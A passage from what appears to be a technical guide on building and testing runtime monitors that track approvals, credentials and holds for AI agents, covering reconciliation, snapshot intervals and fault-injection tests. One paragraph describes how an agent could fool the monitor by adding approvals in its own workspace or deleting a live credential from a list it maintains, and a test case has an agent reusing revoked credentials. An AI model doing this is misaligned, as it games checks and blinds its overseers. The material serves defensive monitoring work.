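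The "resync" option in Kubernetes' client library replays the program's local copy without contacting the server, according to the library's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *cache* (2025). It is therefore not reconciliation, and it would report K3 as present for as long as the local copy contained it.

### The reconciliation procedure

1. Request a complete list of current objects from the system of record, and store the version or time that the list represents.
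2. Match each entry to a fluent by its permanent identifier and its generation, a number or ID that distinguishes successive objects with the same name.
3. List the differences. A fluent without an entry has ended, an entry without a fluent has begun, and an entry with new details has changed.
4. Add a correction event to the record for each difference. Mark it as inferred, and include the range of times in which the change could have happened.
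5. Re-evaluate every verdict that the correction could affect.
6. Report each verdict that changed, with the old verdict, the new one and the evidence.

The Kubernetes client library already does part of this. When it loses its connection and requests a new list, it creates "synthetic deletes" for objects that it knew about but that the list doesn't contain. If it missed the real deletion, it passes on a marker called `DeletedFinalStateUnknown`, with the object's key and a last known copy that may be out of date. The marker has no field for when the deletion could have happened, so a monitor has to add one. For K3, the correction event might look like this:

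```
event          credential ended
object         K3, id 7f21
after          09:05   (issuing event)
no later than  14:00   (missing from snapshot 5120)
cause          unknown
inferred       yes
```

The range matters because K3's status is unknown within it, and a single time would give a wrong or unsupported verdict. If the monitor dated the ending to 14:00, when it detected the ending, K3 would still appear to exist when the task closed at 13:00. If it dated the ending to 09:05, it would clear the agent without evidence.

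Sometimes the snapshot itself narrows the range. According to its documentation, Kubernetes deletes an object in two phases. It records a deletion time when it receives the request, then keeps the object until any required cleanup has finished. A snapshot taken during cleanup therefore contains the time of the request. The builder must decide whether the rule should treat an object at this stage as still existing. For a credential, that depends on whether anyone can still use it.

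Step 5 can also apply to verdicts from after the range in the correction event. A rule with a 24-hour window may depend on what was true a day earlier, so the monitor has to re-evaluate verdicts for up to 24 hours after the range ends. It needs the old trace to do this. If each verdict was stored with the fluents it depended on, the monitor can find the affected verdicts without rechecking all of them.

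### Correcting the verdict on K3

At 13:00 the monitor reported a violation because its record showed K3 as live when the task closed. Suppose the monitor takes its first snapshot of the credential service at 14:00, and K3 is missing from it. The last evidence that K3 existed is the event that issued it at 09:05. The deletion could have come before or after 13:00, so the monitor changes the verdict to unknown.

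Suppose the service also saved a list of its credentials every hour, and the team later loads those lists. K3 is in the 10:05 list but not the 11:05 one, so it was deleted between those times. If the service never reuses a credential's identifier, K3 can't have existed at 13:00, and the monitor withdraws the alarm.

| Evidence | When K3 ended | K3 at 13:00 | Cleanup verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace only | No ending recorded | Live, by inertia | Violated |
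| Snapshot at 14:00 added | After 09:05, by 14:00 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lists from 10:05 and 11:05 added | After 10:05, by 11:05 | Gone | Kept |

If the monitor had read the lists as the service produced them, it would have ended K3 at 11:05 and never raised the alarm.

The same evidence can show whether one rule was broken but not another. The hourly lists show that K3 lasted more than 60 minutes and at most 120, so it kept within a two-hour limit, but the verdict on a 90-minute limit remains unknown. K3 actually lasted 115 minutes and broke the 90-minute limit, but only more frequent snapshots or the service's own log could show this.

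The cleanup verdict could change from violated to kept because the first verdict was based only on inertia. If the monitor had treated K3 as unknown from the start, the verdict would have changed only from unknown to kept.

The monitor should store the old verdict alongside the new one. An engineer may have spent an hour looking for K3 because of the alarm, and the team may have to explain why. An auditor may also need to know what the monitor had reported when someone allowed the agent to continue.

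Reconciliation can also uncover violations. If the approval service's 14:05 list includes A17 and its 15:05 list doesn't, the manager withdrew the approval in that hour. If the service gives every new approval a new number, A17 can't have come back into force by 16:00. A monitor that loads the lists in the evening would change the verdict on the deployment from kept to violated. That is too late to block the release, but the team can still review or undo it.

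### How often to take a snapshot

Frequent snapshots find missed endings sooner, but each one uses computing time and adds load to the service. Let *k* be the cost of a snapshot, *r* the number of missed endings per day, *D* the damage for each day that a fluent stays stale, and *T* the number of days between snapshots. Snapshots then cost *k*/*T* per day. If an ending is equally likely to come at any point between two snapshots, it stays undetected for *T*/2 on average. The total is:

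```
cost per day = k/T + r*D*T/2
```

The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero:

```
-k/T^2 + r*D/2 = 0
T = sqrt(2*k / (r*D))
```

With the invented values *k* = 1, *r* = 0.05 and *D* = 100, *T* is 0.63 days, or about 15 hours.

| Interval | Snapshots, per day | Staleness, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24.0 | 0.1 | 24.1 |
| 6 hours | 4.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 15 hours | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
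| 1 day | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 days | 0.1 | 17.5 | 17.6 |

Rough estimates are good enough, because doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%. The formula takes a square root, so an estimate of the damage that is four times too high only halves the interval.

The rate *r* should include only endings that the monitor would otherwise miss. If a log feed catches 90% of endings, *r* falls to 0.005 and the best interval rises to two days. But one list usually covers many objects. With 100 credentials and no log feed, *r* is 5 per day, and the best interval is about an hour and a half.

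The formula is an approximation that holds when a given fluent is unlikely to end within one interval (*rT* well below 1). For a single fluent in force at the start of an interval, the exact average time spent stale is *T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*. The approximation overstates this time by about 1% when *T* is 15 hours and by 12% when *T* is seven days.

Endings must also be spread evenly over time. If the cleanup job runs at 11:00 every day, a daily snapshot at 11:05 finds its deletions within five minutes, while one at 10:55 leaves them undetected for almost 24 hours. Finally, the damage must build up steadily. A stale A17 does no harm until the agent deploys, when it may do a great deal, so a check at deployment protects the team better than any schedule.

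The most economical interval may also be too long to settle a verdict. With snapshots 15 hours apart, the first one after K3 was issued might come at 22:00 and would show only that K3 ended between 09:05 and 22:00. For a rule with a fixed deadline, the monitor should take an extra snapshot at the deadline. A snapshot at 13:00 would have settled the verdict on the cleanup rule, regardless of the regular schedule.

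### How a snapshot can damage a correct record

Comparing whole states does not guarantee correctness. In *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2022) found 46 serious bugs in ten Kubernetes controllers, which use this method. For a monitor, the main danger is that a misleading snapshot overwrites a correct record.

**Reused names.** Suppose the cleanup job deletes K3 at 11:00 and another program creates a new credential called K3 at 11:03. A monitor that matches by name finds K3 in every hourly list and misses the deletion. Kubernetes allows such reuse, and its client library may report the deletion and the new object as a single update. The library's documentation recommends comparing the objects' unique identifiers when a program needs to detect the difference. A monitor that did this would record one ending and one beginning. If a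 service provides no such identifier, the creation time is a reasonable substitute.

The monitor can wrongly end a state if it relies on an old snapshot. For example, it may process K3's issuing event at 09:05 and then receive a list from a server whose copy dates from 09:04. K3 isn't in the list, so the monitor marks it as ended. In Kubernetes, some types of read can return data much older than what the client has already received. A client can avoid this by requesting the most recent data, or data no older than a version it names.

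Since version 1.36, four built-in Kubernetes controllers check before acting whether their local copy is at least as new as their own last write, and if it isn't, they skip the run and try again later (Kubernetes, 2026). A monitor makes no writes, so it should compare the snapshot with the newest event it has processed from that service. It should use the version of the whole list, because an entry's own version shows only when that entry last changed. Kubernetes stores these versions as strings of digits, which programs must compare as numbers because alphabetical order would put "9" after "10".

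Kubernetes' *KEP-5647* (2025), the design document for the safeguard, warns that a faulty check could make a controller skip an object forever. Kubernetes counts the skipped runs, and a monitor should too, raising an alert if they continue. The document also proposes that certain controllers read an object directly before some disruptive decisions, such as treating a machine's lease as expired. A monitor could likewise read H2 directly before ending it, because wrongly ending a hold can hide a violation.

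Reconciliation can also create a stale entry if it ignores events still waiting in a queue. GitHub's *Automated cherry pick of #115620* describes such a bug in the Kubernetes client library. If a short-lived object's creation event was still in the queue when a new list arrived, the library could miss the deletion and keep the object indefinitely. The library's newer queue compares each list with waiting events as well as stored objects, and a monitor should do the same.

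**Incomplete lists.** Services often return long lists in pages. In an example from Kubernetes, a cluster has 1,253 pods, its basic units of running software, and the server returns 500 at a time. A monitor that stopped after the first page would wrongly conclude that the other 753 pods had been deleted. The list is complete only when the server returns an empty "continue" token. A token expires after five minutes by default, and the client may then have to start again.

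A list can also shrink without an error if the monitor's account loses permission to view some entries. A partial list is good evidence that the objects in it exist, but it can't show that any others have ended. If an unusual number of objects disappear at once, the monitor should mark them as unknown and read a few directly before recording any as ended. NVIDIA's software treats interrupted operations similarly. It distinguishes absent, complete, partial and unknown results, and it doesn't move a machine to its next state while the result is unknown.

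Snapshots can miss a state that ends and is renewed between them. If the manager withdraws A17 at 14:10 and reinstates it under the same number at 14:50, the lists from 14:05 and 15:05 both contain it. A deployment at 14:30 would break the rule, but the monitor would find nothing to correct.

If the entry's version number or last-changed time differs between the two lists, the monitor should treat A17 as unknown for that hour, although the change may have been only an edit to a comment. The service's history could show what changed, but it may not go back far enough. Kubernetes clusters typically keep changes for five minutes by default, so a monitor that reads once an hour can't recover most of them. It would have to receive changes continuously and use the hourly list as a backup. A Kubernetes client that falls too far behind is supposed to clear its local copy and request a new list. A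 monitor should replace only its current state and keep its record of the past, because earlier verdicts depend on that record.

If the monitor reads approvals from a settings file in the agent's own workspace, the agent can add an approval, and reconciliation will copy it into the record as a correction. Similarly, if the agent maintains the list of credentials, it could pass the cleanup rule by removing K3 from the list while the credential still works. The monitor should instead read from the issuing service, through an account the agent can't use, and the agent should have no permission to change the entries there.

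Where no such source exists, the monitor can apply a stricter test to corrections that favour the agent. If an approval disappears from the file, the monitor can accept the change, since the worst result is a false alarm. A new approval, a missing hold or a missing credential could hide a violation, so each needs confirmation from a log or a person outside the agent's control. Until the confirmation arrives, the monitor should report the affected verdicts as unknown.

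## Testing a monitor for stale state

A monitor can do well on today's agent benchmarks and still treat ended approvals as live, because the recorded runs contain so few approvals. Kekatos and colleagues looked for approvals in AgentDojo, τ-bench, STAC (a collection of attacks on agents) and R-Judge (a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe).

| Benchmark | Runs or records | Approval among the agent's actions | User's permission before the change |
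|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
| STAC | 483 | 6 | 3 |
| R-Judge | 571 | 2 | Not counted |
| τ-bench | 1,980 | 0 | 1,039 |

AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, which lack real timestamps, also have no structured record of state.

The benchmarks differ mainly in how much the user takes part. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone. STAC averages 2.6 user turns per run, but its attacks insert the harmful step without going back to the user. τ-bench averages seven user turns, and its policies require the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything. That makes τ-bench the best starting point for a test of approvals, but its runs have no attack labels, and the researchers counted the permissions users gave but not the ones they took back.

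The 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs that their rules flagged is therefore a measure of missing approvals, not stale ones. With no approvals to find, the rules worked as a list of risky actions, and a keyword filter would have flagged the same runs. A stale approval would have suppressed an alarm rather than caused one. Since no approval ever began, none could go stale, and a monitor that never ended approvals would get the same 29.3% as one that ended them all on time.

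Research on agents that keep information between tasks has the same gap. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of 435 works addressed authority, and that almost none included a way to revoke a permission during use or let it expire.

Artificial traces can fill part of the gap. Kekatos and colleagues generated 1,400 traces for seven rules, and MonPoly gave the right verdict on every one. It also passed 780 tests in which they altered a trace, for example by moving an approval across a time limit or inserting an irrelevant event. They caution that they wrote the traces to fit the same rules, so the perfect scores show only that the logic works as specified. A builder should still run such tests first, because they catch errors such as a 24-hour limit that accepts hour 24. But the correct verdict on each trace depends only on the events in it, so the tests can't show what happens when an event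 is missing from the trace.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a benchmark built from arithmetic tools, so a program can work out the correct sequence of calls for each task and score a run without a human or model judge. A test for stale state also needs known correct answers, but it must include states that end without a call from the agent.

### How Sieve finds bugs

Sieve is the tool with which Sun and colleagues found the 46 bugs in ten Kubernetes controllers. It first runs a controller on an ordinary task and records every change to the cluster. It then repeats the task while disturbing what the controller can see, and compares the two runs. The disturbances come in three kinds:

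| What the controller sees | How Sieve causes it | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| A half-finished change | Crashes the controller between two of its updates | 11 |
| A stale state | Reconnects it to a server with an old copy | 19 |
| No sign of a state that came and went | Blocks its notifications until a later event cancels the earlier one | 7 |

Testing also found the other nine bugs, but the disturbances didn't directly cause them. Developers had confirmed 35 of the 46 bugs and fixed 22 by the time the paper was published.

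An agent monitor could easily have a stale-state bug like this one in a MongoDB controller. A test shut down a database cluster and created a new one with the same name. Sieve then connected the controller to a server whose copy of the data still showed the old cluster marked for deletion. The controller deleted the new cluster because it matched clusters by name instead of by permanent identifier.

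Sieve compares the final states of the two runs and how often each object was created or deleted. The counts matter because a fault can leave the final state unchanged. In one case, a controller deleted a working proxy and later recreated it, so users lost service in between but the final state was correct. These comparisons detected 45 of the 46 bugs, while error messages and crashes revealed only 5. Eight of the 227 test failures (3.5%) were false positives. Sieve keeps this rate low by ignoring values that vary between undisturbed runs, such as IP addresses.

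Sieve also chooses its faults instead of injecting them at random. One bug appeared only if the controller crashed within a window of about 0.7 milliseconds, in a test that took more than seven minutes. Sieve skips disturbances that can't affect what the controller does. This removed between 47% and 99.6% of the possible tests, and testing each controller then took less than seven hours on 11 machines.

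To test an agent monitor with this method, the tester needs a separate record of what was true. Sieve treats the undisturbed run as correct, but a monitor can be wrong in that run too. In the release example, the rule for approval A17 does not end the approval when the task closes at 13:00. The monitor keeps A17 in force whether or not anyone disturbs the trace, so comparing the two runs would show no difference.

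### Recording what was true

The simplest way to get that record is to run the agent against test versions of the approval service, credential service and incident system. Each service writes its changes to a truth record that neither the agent nor the monitor can read. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a simulated environment that could serve as a base. The environment can schedule changes that the agent didn't cause, logs every event, and runs the same way each time when given the same starting state and seed. For example, a scheduled event could lift hold H2 at noon while the agent is doing something else.

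Several recent tests of agents separate what happened from what appeared to happen in this way. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), the program that carries out a tool call records whether the operation ran, while the agent sees only the altered response. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) takes its outcome labels from the service's stored data rather than from the agent's final message.

The tester must also confirm that each fault took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten kinds of fault into a program that runs agents' tool calls, but couldn't tell from the records afterwards whether a response had been lost or delayed. Xu had to run more trials with a receipt for each fault. The fault injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) writes such receipts to a separate file. Without them, a tester could conclude that a monitor handles a lost withdrawal correctly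 when the withdrawal had in fact arrived.

### Injecting the faults

The inventory of endings supplies the test cases. For each ending, the tester records an undisturbed run and then applies every fault that could affect it:

| Fault | How to inject it | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lost event | Remove the withdrawal of A17 from the monitor's feed | A17 stays in force |
| Late event | Deliver the deletion of K3 after the task closes | A false alarm that the monitor never corrects |
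| Wrong order | Deliver the withdrawal before the approval | A17 begins and never ends |
| Ending outside the trace | Lift H2 directly in the incident system | H2 stays in force |
| Restart | Stop the monitor and reload an older copy of its fluents | An ended state comes back |
| Old snapshot | Answer a query with a list from before K3 existed | K3 ends too early |

Each test run in which the event that ends a state is missing from the trace needs to be paired with a run that has the same trace but in which the state remains in force. Without these pairs, a monitor that flagged every deployment would get a perfect score. A monitor that reads only the trace will get one run in each pair wrong unless it returns "unknown".

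Tests should also vary the timing of events. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user revokes a task after 45 minutes. Requests before the revocation must succeed, and a request at minute 50 must fail. Another case has a request in progress when the user revokes the task. In a hostile version, the agent saves its credentials and tries them again after the revocation. For A17, the tester should likewise place the withdrawal well before the deployment, just before it, and between the monitor's check and the deployment taking effect.

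A restart test should also destroy undelivered events, since a crash can destroy them. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, tried this with a swarm of four robots whose missions a language model plans. They destroyed the program that collected the robots' events, along with everything it had not yet passed on. When that program numbered the events, the monitor kept wrongly reporting that all was well for the remaining 22 time steps. When each robot numbered its own events, the error lasted 7 steps, until a robot's next report exposed the gap. The error disappeared only when the monitor limited its verdicts to the period for which every robot had confirmed its reports.

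A tester can replay recorded runs through several monitors without running the agent again. If a monitor queries a service, the replay must answer from the truth record as it stood at that point in the recorded run. A replay can't show how an agent reacts to a blocked call, so a monitor that blocks actions needs some live runs.

### What to count

The tester should record four measures for each fluent:

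```
missed violations = "kept" verdicts on real violations / real violations
false alarms      = "violated" verdicts on compliant actions / compliant actions
unknown verdicts  = "unknown" verdicts / all verdicts
time stale        = time the monitor holds F true after F has ended
```

If a rule depends on several fluents, the tester should disturb one at a time to find which one caused the error. The tester should total the time the monitor treats a live state as ended separately from the time it treats an ended state as live, because a combined total would hide which way the monitor errs. If the monitor corrects past verdicts, the tester should score it both at the moment of action and after the correction.

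Counting "unknown" verdicts prevents a monitor from scoring well by always returning "unknown". In one of the swarm tests, the robots sent only short summaries of their activity. The monitor made no false claims that all was well, but returned "unknown" at all 69 checks. When the robots sent full reports and summaries, it still made no false claims and returned "unknown" at 26.

The effect on the agent's work matters too. Shraga and colleagues tested a fixed age limit on approvals in a simulated sensor network, and the average reward fell from −960 to −1,200. Their own adaptive limit left the reward at −960 and let no outdated approvals through. They recommend reporting how often the system falls back on its alternative action, because a check that rejects nearly everything also lets few outdated approvals through.

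### A worked comparison

Suppose a tester simulates 100 days. Each day, a manager gives an approval at 09:00, the agent deploys once, and the test ends at 17:00. The agent deploys at noon on 50 days and at 16:00 on the other 50. The approval stays in force on 60 days. On the other 40, the manager withdraws it, and the tester removes the withdrawal from the monitor's feed. The withdrawal comes 90 minutes before the deployment on 20 of these days and 10 minutes before on the other 20. Each of these three groups of days is split equally between noon and 16:00 deployments.

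The tester compares four monitors. The first lets approvals persist, the second ends them after four hours, and the third reads the approval service's list at five past every hour. The fourth does the same as the third and also queries the service at each deployment.

| Monitor | Missed violations, of 40 | False alarms, of 60 | Later changed to unknown | Average time stale per withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
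| Persistence | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3 h 50 min |
| Expiry after four hours | 20 | 30 | 0 | 55 min |
| Hourly reconciliation | 20 | 0 | 20 | 25 min |
| Hourly reconciliation and a query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 min |

Expiry and hourly reconciliation miss the same number of violations, but on different days. Expiry misses all 20 violations at noon, when every approval is only three hours old. It also flags every deployment at 16:00, including the 30 that had approval. Reconciliation misses the 20 withdrawals that came 10 minutes before a deployment. The next hourly list shows that those approvals are gone but not whether they ended before the deployment, so the monitor changes its verdicts on those deployments to unknown.

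The query eliminates missed violations but cuts the average time stale by only two and a half minutes. A low average is therefore weak evidence that a monitor catches violations. Catching them depends more on whether the fluent is stale when the agent acts.

If the fluent were a hold with the same start and end times, persistence would miss no violations but raise 40 false alarms, while expiry would miss 30 violations and raise 20 false alarms. Averaging over approvals and holds would hide the difference between them, so each fluent needs its own results.

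The test also contains far more withdrawals than real use would. If 1% of real deployments followed a withdrawn approval, with the same mix of times as in the test, expiry would catch 5 of the 10 violations in 1,000 deployments and raise 495 false alarms. About 1 alarm in 100 would be real, compared with 2 in 5 in the test.

### Acceptance criteria

Someone judging a monitor could require the following:

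1. The tests cover every ending in the inventory. When nothing disturbs the feed, the monitor ends the right fluent each time.
2. For actions that could do serious harm, the monitor never returns "kept" merely because no ending arrived. It queries the system of record, and if it gets no answer, it returns "unknown" or blocks the action.
3. The builder states the longest time that each fluent can stay stale, and no test exceeds it, including tests with a paused feed or a restart.
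4. After a restart, no ended state comes back and no live state disappears.
5. False alarms and unknown verdicts stay below a limit that the team set before testing, based on realistic frequencies and on how many cases people can review in a day. Each unknown verdict names the fluent that caused it.
6. Switching off any safeguard makes at least one test fail.
7. The results give counts for each fluent, and the truth record comes from a source that the monitor doesn't use.

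The sixth criterion concerns the tests themselves. When Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues removed the detection of missing sequence numbers, their monitor wrongly reported that all was well after a lost event but not after a robot fell silent. When they instead removed the clock that detects silence, it gave the false report only after a robot fell silent. A test with only one of these faults would have made one safeguard look unnecessary. When Xu switched off reconciliation, all 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash stayed unresolved, but none ran twice, so a count of duplicates alone would not have shown the difference. For a monitor that ends approvals, the natural comparison is a copy that never ends them, like the one Santos-Grueiro used to test PORTICO.

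How much a clean result proves depends on the number of tests. If the monitor missed no violations in 300 varied runs, that would show with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 1%, provided the runs are a fair sample of real use. Replaying one run 300 times would show only that the monitor gives consistent results on that run.

The release team's original monitor fails the first criterion on all nine endings in its inventory. The tester can't write down the correct verdict for one of them, the closing of the task, until the manager says what A17 covers.
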